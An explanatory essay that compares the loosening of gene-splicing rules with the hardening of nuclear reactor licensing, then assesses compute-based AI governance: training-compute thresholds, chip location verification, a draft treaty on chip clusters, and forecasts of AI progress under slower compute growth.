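In 1976 the US government imposed strict rules on gene splicing, and by the early 1980s it had lifted them for most experiments. Its rules for licensing nuclear reactors grew much more demanding over the same years, and Congress and the president did not seriously try to loosen them until 2024. Both were institutional limits that the government could have lifted at any time.

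### The pause on gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Biologists usually put the combined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it each time the cell divides. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

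Berg and a small group of colleagues met at MIT in April 1974 and published an open letter in *Science* that July. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

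About 150 scientists and several lawyers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Little money was at stake yet. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the technique had no practical applications so far, but predicts important ones.

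The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned the principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to one with airlocks and sealed cabinets (P4), and three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Experiments with random pieces of human or monkey DNA, for example, needed either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory with an especially weak strain. NIH banned a few kinds of experiment. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal grants, although most companies said they would follow them.

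Some local politicians wanted stricter limits. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in July 1976 the city council called for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 work, which it later extended. A panel of residents then spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In early 1977 it recommended letting the research proceed with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

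### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The scientific case for strict rules weakened quickly. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had supported the pause and bred a weakened strain of *E. coli* for NIH, told its director in 1977 that he no longer thought the standard laboratory strain, K-12, was dangerous. K-12 had lived in laboratories for decades and could barely survive in the gut. Infectious disease specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June concluded that adding foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ.

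NIH also ran a direct test. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice even in tiny doses, into K-12 and fed the live bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. Critics pointed out that some of the spliced DNA caused infections when the researchers injected it, and that a test of one virus in one strain of bacteria could not represent every possible experiment.

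NIH revised the guidelines in December 1978, exempting about a third of experiments and easing the rules for many others. It relaxed them again in 1980 and 1982, by which time most experiments were exempt. More than a dozen bills to regulate the field had failed in Congress.

Insulin gave companies a reason to care about the guidelines. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to use P4 facilities at a British germ warfare laboratory, where contamination ruined its work. Its rival Genentech, a San Francisco start-up, built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated as much less risky, and announced success that September. US regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982. Manufacturing it required vats far larger than the 10 litres the guidelines generally allowed, so NIH first made exceptions and later dropped the limit.

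Berg has long argued that the process worked because NIH could start with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in. He has also said it would be harder to repeat, since the scientists of 1974 worked at public institutions and few had commercial ties. Susan Wright, a historian of science, gives more weight to commercial competition. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that the Falmouth experts answered a narrow question, whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and that policymakers treated the answer as a general finding of safety.

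The order of events supports Berg's explanation of the first relaxation. Curtiss changed his mind and the Falmouth group met more than a year before Genentech's announcement, when the industry was still tiny. But many of the biologists who judged the evidence also wanted to do the experiments, so they had a stake in the outcome. Wright's explanation fits the later changes better. NIH had much less direct evidence about industrial vats and other organisms than about K-12 in a flask, and by then it was hearing from drug companies with a product to sell.

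### How reactors became slow and expensive

In the 1970s, an American utility needed a federal permit to build a reactor and later a federal licence to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission granted both until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Bernard Cohen, a physicist and advocate of nuclear power, reported in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that the time from starting a project to breaking ground rose from 16 months in 1967 to 54 months in 1980. Construction took about seven years for reactors finished in 1971 and 12 for those finished in 1980.

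A 2008 Congressional Budget Office study of 75 reactors showed that costs rose faster than utilities expected. Its figures are in 2006 dollars per kilowatt and leave out interest.

| Construction began | Reactors | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 |
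| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 |

Regulation caused part of this. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to carry out full environmental reviews, which held up licences for well over a year. Regulators tightened fire protection after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. They required hundreds of changes across the industry after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. According to Cohen, new requirements over the 1970s increased the steel needed for a plant of the same output by 41% and the piping by 50%.

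Extra material alone cannot explain a nearly fourfold increase in cost. Rule changes during construction added more, because crews had to tear out finished work and wait for new drawings. A team led by Philip Eash-Gates and Jessika Trancik of MIT found in 2020 that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Regulation caused some of that and poor management caused some, but nobody has convincingly separated the two.

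### Falling demand and high interest rates

US reactor orders collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but they eventually cancelled every one ordered between 1974 and 1978 and ordered no more until 2008.

Before the 1973 oil shock, electricity demand grew by about 7% a year, which doubles it in a decade. Growth then fell to between 2% and 3%, and at 2.5% doubling takes 28 years. This left utilities with far more capacity on order than they could use. They cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones, which is good evidence that nuclear regulation was not their only problem.

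Interest made every delay more expensive. If a utility borrows at a yearly rate r and spends the money evenly over T years, then:

cost with interest ÷ cost without = ((1 + r)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + r))

| Construction time | Interest added at 7% | Interest added at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 23% | 43% |
| 12 years | 54% | 113% |

Doubling the construction time adds 31 percentage points at the lower rate and 70 at the higher one. Interest rates well above 10% around 1980 therefore greatly increased the harm from regulatory delay, though part of the interest only made up for inflation.

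Slower demand probably explains most of the halt in orders during the 1970s. Regulation, the accident, cheap coal and, from the 1990s, cheap gas better explain why nuclear power did not recover later. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) counts 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978. Of those authorised since, only two have entered service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC approved them in 2012, after a review of about four years. They opened seven years late and cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion, so even an instant licence would not have prevented most of the delay and extra cost.

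South Korea avoided the American pattern. It modelled many of its safety rules on American ones, but a single state-owned utility built a few standard designs repeatedly while demand was growing fast. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that South Korean construction costs fell by about half between the first reactors of the 1970s and those begun in 2008. The figures come from the utility, and critics say no outsider has audited them. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so some of the apparent savings may have come from weak checks. Still, South Korea's example suggests that similar rules cost much less when the design and the builder stay the same.

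### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the NRC to review reactors more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement to include "enabling" nuclear power. It also lowered the hourly fees for applicants with advanced designs. The NRC had finished 30 of its 36 tasks under the Act by the end of November 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *December Regulatory Implementation Summary* (2025).

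The Foundation for American Innovation's *What's in the ADVANCE Act* called some of the act's provisions on faster reviews "inevitably toothless" because agencies have often missed deadlines that Congress set. President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor, and backs the deadline with a cap on fees. The NRC charges applicants for each hour its staff spend on a review, so a long review costs the agency money under the cap.

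The NRC has since changed its procedures. Public hearings on disputed applications used to take years, partly because they often waited for the staff's technical review. The agency now plans to run both at once and finish most hearings in about a year, or about six months for the simplest (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). It has also told its independent safety committee to focus on new kinds of reactor and the most important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

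Reactor approvals got faster. In September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, a permit to build a 300 MW reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review, four months shorter than planned (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). In November it approved four 80 MW reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas on an 18-month review schedule. That was its third advanced reactor permit of the year, according to the NRC (2026).

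Neither builder has committed to construction. The Tennessee Valley Authority has not set a construction date and is still negotiating with industry partners over how to share the costs. Dow may make a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and expects to start the reactors in the early 2030s if it goes ahead (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). Both projects also need a separate operating licence, and a critic quoted in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site* (Udinmwen, 2026) objects that the NRC has put off important safety questions. TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, is already building in Wyoming and still expects to open in 2031, although it lost its lead contractor in September (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026).

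### Reactors for data centres

Technology companies will get nuclear power sooner from old reactors than from new ones. Owners are trying to restart three closed plants with a combined 2.25 GW, about a tenth of what SemiAnalysis expected US data centres to add in 2026. McDermott (2026) reports in *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* that all three had shut mainly because their electricity was too expensive.

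| Plant | Buyer | Expected restart |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | No technology company | By March 2027 |
| Crane (Three Mile Island), Pennsylvania | Microsoft | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Google | Early 2029 |

Palisades has the NRC's approval to restart, but its owner paused fuel loading in August after a fuel assembly tilted. Crane is the Three Mile Island reactor that the accident left intact. Its owner, Constellation, plans to spend $1.6 billion restarting it under a 20-year contract with Microsoft. That is roughly $1,900 per kilowatt, an eighth of what Vogtle's new reactors cost. Crane also needed a grid connection, and federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights from another of its plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

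Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that the owners are not spending enough to make the old plants adequately safe, especially as extreme weather gets worse.

New reactors for data centres are at an earlier stage. Amazon has the right to buy the first 320 MW from a plant planned near Richland, Washington, but at the end of November no one had applied to the NRC for permission to build it (Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026)). AI companies that cannot get enough grid power will therefore mostly have to use gas for the rest of this decade.

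### Why one limit dissolved and the other hardened

| | Gene splicing, 1974–1982 | Reactors, from the 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Who gained from looser rules | Biologists, universities, drug companies | Reactor makers, and utilities that no longer needed many reactors |
| Safety evidence | Reassuring within about three years | Slow to accumulate |
| Serious accident | None known | Three Mile Island, then Chernobyl in 1986 |
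| Substitutes | None for most research; animal insulin for patients | Coal, then gas |

The safety evidence differed largely because of what each group had to prove. A biologist could test in a few weeks whether bacteria infected mice. Reactor accidents are meant to be so rare that operating experience provides little evidence about them for decades. To show with 95% confidence that meltdowns happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, an industry needs about 30,000 reactor-years without one, which would take a hundred reactors 300 years. Regulators therefore have to rely on calculations, and an accident such as Three Mile Island discredits those calculations as well as the plant.

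All four factors point the same way, so two cases cannot show which mattered most. The recent loosening of reactor licensing is a further clue, because in 2024 demand for electricity was rising again and some buyers would pay extra for reactors, while substitutes still existed and there was no decisive new evidence about reactor safety. Data centres gave existing plants customers who could make a restart profitable, but they were not the original cause of the loosening. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act three months before Microsoft announced its contract for Crane, and many of the act's supporters cared more about climate change or competition with Russia and China.

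The form of the gene-splicing rules also made them easier to loosen than the reactor rules. NIH's director could rewrite the guidelines on the advice of a standing committee, which met several times a year and saw each new result. The NRC's requirements were spread across formal regulations, individual licences and hearing procedures that opponents could defend in court. Loosening them has taken an Act of Congress, a presidential order and a long series of new rules. A later government could reverse any of these while a reactor is still under construction.

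## Governance proposals that rely on scarce chips

Most serious proposals for governing frontier AI would regulate chips, or the computing power they supply, rather than algorithms, data or researchers. The European Union and California already have laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute, and the US Congress is close to requiring security checks on exported chips. A treaty to limit large chip clusters exists only as a nonprofit's draft. Better algorithms weaken all three approaches because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

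### Four properties of compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the standard case for governing AI through compute. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse a particular buyer, whereas nobody can keep a published algorithm from a particular person. Compute is quantifiable, in chips or in FLOP. Very few companies make the most advanced chips.

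Of these properties, the concentration of the supply chain has held up best. TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and ASML still makes every commercial EUV machine. Nvidia has more competition than it did in 2023. Shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled in one quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but TSMC fabricates those too. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

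Whether anyone can detect a training run depends on its size. The table assumes that a developer trains for 90 days on H100s running at 40% of full speed, the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3.1.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.6 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 5.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 55 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 163,000 | 276 MW |

Outsiders can find and measure the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which would be equivalent to about 105,000 H100s. A 5.5 MW site is much harder to pick out, since many factories use more power. Developers can make detection harder still by spreading a training run over several smaller sites.

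FLOP are easy to count, but they have become a poorer guide to what chips can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap set in FLOP would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

Excludability looks weakest. Smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and Huawei allegedly used front companies to buy more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS. The US government has also repeatedly changed which sales it refuses, and Lawfare calculated that the H200 sales now allowed could let China train models at least as good as the best American ones.

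The chip shortage makes it easier for suppliers to exclude buyers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, to hand over lists of their customers before it allocates any chips. A neocloud that refuses will probably lose its chips to a rival. If chips were plentiful, it could more easily buy from a supplier that required less information.

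The three proposals rely on different physical limits and on different institutions:

| Proposal | Physical limit | Who has to keep doing their job | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | Dangerous capabilities need very many chips | Regulators who revise the number, developers who count honestly | In force in the EU and California |
| Chip location checks | Signals cannot outrun light | US Commerce Department, chip designers | Bill attached to the defence package, not yet law |
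| Treaty on chip clusters | Few factories can make the chips | The US and Chinese governments, inspectors | Draft by a nonprofit |

### Thresholds of training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

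California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. The threshold first appeared in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

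A developer can count its training compute in two ways:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 arises because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and about twice as many operations in the backward pass. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the estimate from the chip count is 4 × 10²⁵. An outsider who knows the size of the data centre and the length of the run can therefore roughly check a developer's figure. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below the American one.

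Training compute is also a weaker indicator of what a model can do than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The EU and California both count later training towards the compute total, but not the compute customers use to run the finished model.

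### Rising algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If it rises by a constant factor each year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly factor)^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, barely above the European threshold. More recently, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a slightly faster rate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

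| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 3.5-fold (central estimate) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 years |
| 37-fold (high end) | 7 × 10²² | 8 months |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, which costs $175 million at $2.50 an hour. At the central rate, the same capability would cost $14 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

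Legislators expected some of this. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament and can designate a model that falls below it. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. Someone has to keep revising these thresholds, as with the supercomputer limits that the Stanford study examined in 1995.

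Regulators will disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. They would have to lower it about 3.5-fold every year to keep covering the same capability, which would soon bring in universities and small companies, but they would have to raise it to keep covering only the leading developers. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, they now use nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 2% of that.

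*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the best-known argument for monitoring the leading developers. Better algorithms let more developers reach a given capability, but they also let the largest developers do more with the compute they have. The companies with the most compute will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and governments that monitor them get a warning before it spreads.

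The length of the warning depends on how fast the followers' budgets grow. A developer that can buy 10²⁵ FLOP has about one-fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed 3.5-fold a year, they alone would close that gap in about three years. If the developer's compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, the gap would close in less than two.

That reply is right about who reaches a given level of skill first, but the spread can still do harm. If that level is enough to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the leader's greater skill protects nobody unless someone has used the lead time to build defences. If the leader publishes its model's weights, there is no lead time in which to build them.

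### Chip location checks

A location check tests whether an exported chip is still in a country where it is allowed to be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is unsuitable because its signals often cannot get through data centre walls and attackers can fake them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of methods, favours measuring communication delay instead.

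A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 400 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

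The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, puts the method's median accuracy at about 60 miles with a dozen or more landmarks. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

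Part of the location check relies on a physical limit, since no signal can travel faster than light. The rest depends on ordinary computer security, because anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer the check from a computer in Malaysia while the chip itself ran in China. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would pass.

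The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would not necessarily require delay-based checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists them among several acceptable mechanisms, including on-site audits and certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips. A House committee's March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the act calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice.

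Industry has given mixed signals about whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could implement the checks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on H100s.

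Nvidia has since taken a step in this direction on its own. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips, though it has given no start date. The software monitors more than 100,000 chips so far. If most are recent models, their computing power equals roughly 1% of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. According to Voltgrid News, the software relies on signed reports that work only on the Blackwell and Rubin generations, so it cannot find a smuggled H100.

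Critics have also compared location checks to the Clipper encryption system, which gave federal agencies copies of the keys. The comparison is loose, because a delay measurement shows only roughly where a chip is, not what it is being used for. Foreign buyers may still dislike having American monitoring software in their data centres, and Huawei could market its chips as free of it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security would also have to act when a chip fails to respond to a location check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as "extremely constrained". Automatic checks would help a small agency choose which sites to visit, but its staff would still have to visit them.

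The bill has good prospects because congressional leaders have agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China denounced that plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the other bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including ASML's.

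### Old chips and new sales

All three bills deal mainly with chips that companies have yet to sell. That sounds like a serious weakness, with millions of chips already in use, but most of the world's AI compute is very new. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If growth stays steady, cumulative sales double at the same pace, and:

share of all compute sold in the last t months = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ 9)

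If the total compute ever sold doubles every nine months, half of it is always less than nine months old, and three-quarters is less than 18 months old. An 18-month ban would therefore apply to three-quarters of the compute the world had bought by the time the ban ended. If security checks became compulsory for exports in December 2027, they would cover half of all exported compute by about September 2028.

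A cut in supply takes effect just as quickly. The table shows the world's compute after a cut, as a share of what it would have been with sales growing 2.5-fold a year. The calculation assumes no chips wear out.

| Change in sales | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stay at today's level | 77% | 45% | 24% |
| Sales halve, then stay level | 58% | 31% | 15% |
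| Sales stop | 40% | 16% | 6% |

These cuts slow growth but leave existing chips with their owners. The world had about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of full speed, they could repeat Grok 4's whole training run in 16 hours, and better algorithms would keep making them more useful. A limit on sales can hold back the next generation of models, but a government that wants to stop the present one also has to control existing chips.

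### A treaty on chip clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, believes that a superintelligent AI built with today's methods could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the institute in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

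The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and require supervision for those above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. People could keep using existing AI models.

The 16-chip limit follows from the training limit. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape registration is too slow to break the ban. But a thousand H100s could do it in a month while drawing only 1.7 MW. Inspectors could not count on noticing the building that housed them, so they would need a nearly complete inventory of chips.

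Most AI chips would be easy to inventory because five companies hold 71% of the compute, but the rest would be very difficult. If inspectors missed 1% of the chips that existed at the end of 2025, those chips would be equivalent to 220,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. Smugglers had already moved three times that many into China.

Efficiency gains are an even greater problem for the treaty than for the thresholds now in law. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, then about 15 months after MIRI wrote the draft, 16 H100s running for a year could match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieved at the time of writing. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into more efficient training, which is much harder to police than chips because it can be done on a whiteboard. They would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies to police it.

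They thought the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but warned that new methods could undermine it. They also accepted that governments lacked the political will. No government has adopted the draft. The treaty would require the United States and China to open their data centres to inspection while each is tightening export controls against the other. It would also have to survive changes of government, since a country that withdrew could resume training as soon as it had its chips back.

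### AI progress with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues give the most explicit estimate of how long a limit on compute would delay AI progress. They forecast the "time horizon" of AI agents, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

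Their model has two parts. An agent's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments. Both compute and the time horizon grew at steady exponential rates in those years. Given these facts, the model implies:

future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

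If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and its doubling time goes from seven months to 14.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions, that the time horizon rises by a constant percentage for each percentage increase in compute. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same training methods. The prediction held fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, with ten times the compute making the time horizon nearly three times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

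The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, which keep compute growing at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This slowdown would delay agents completing month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. If the levelling off is real, the delays get even longer, and the one for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

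The result depends heavily on the assumption that experiments, rather than researchers, limit algorithmic progress. OpenAI's staff value extra compute more than extra colleagues, which supports this assumption. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow growth in the time horizon by about 45%. AI systems that do research could change the result more, because the best models are getting better at making use of each experiment. If that continued, efficiency could keep rising without more compute.

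With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, efficiency accounts for roughly 44% of the combined growth.

| Growth in compute | Doubling time if efficiency slows with compute | Doubling time if efficiency keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half that rate (2.2-fold a year) | 14 months | 10 months |
| None | Progress eventually stops | 16 months |

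Going from one-day tasks to one-month tasks takes between four and five doublings of task length. Halving the growth of compute would increase the time needed from about two and a half years to five if efficiency gains also slowed, but only to about three and a half if they did not.
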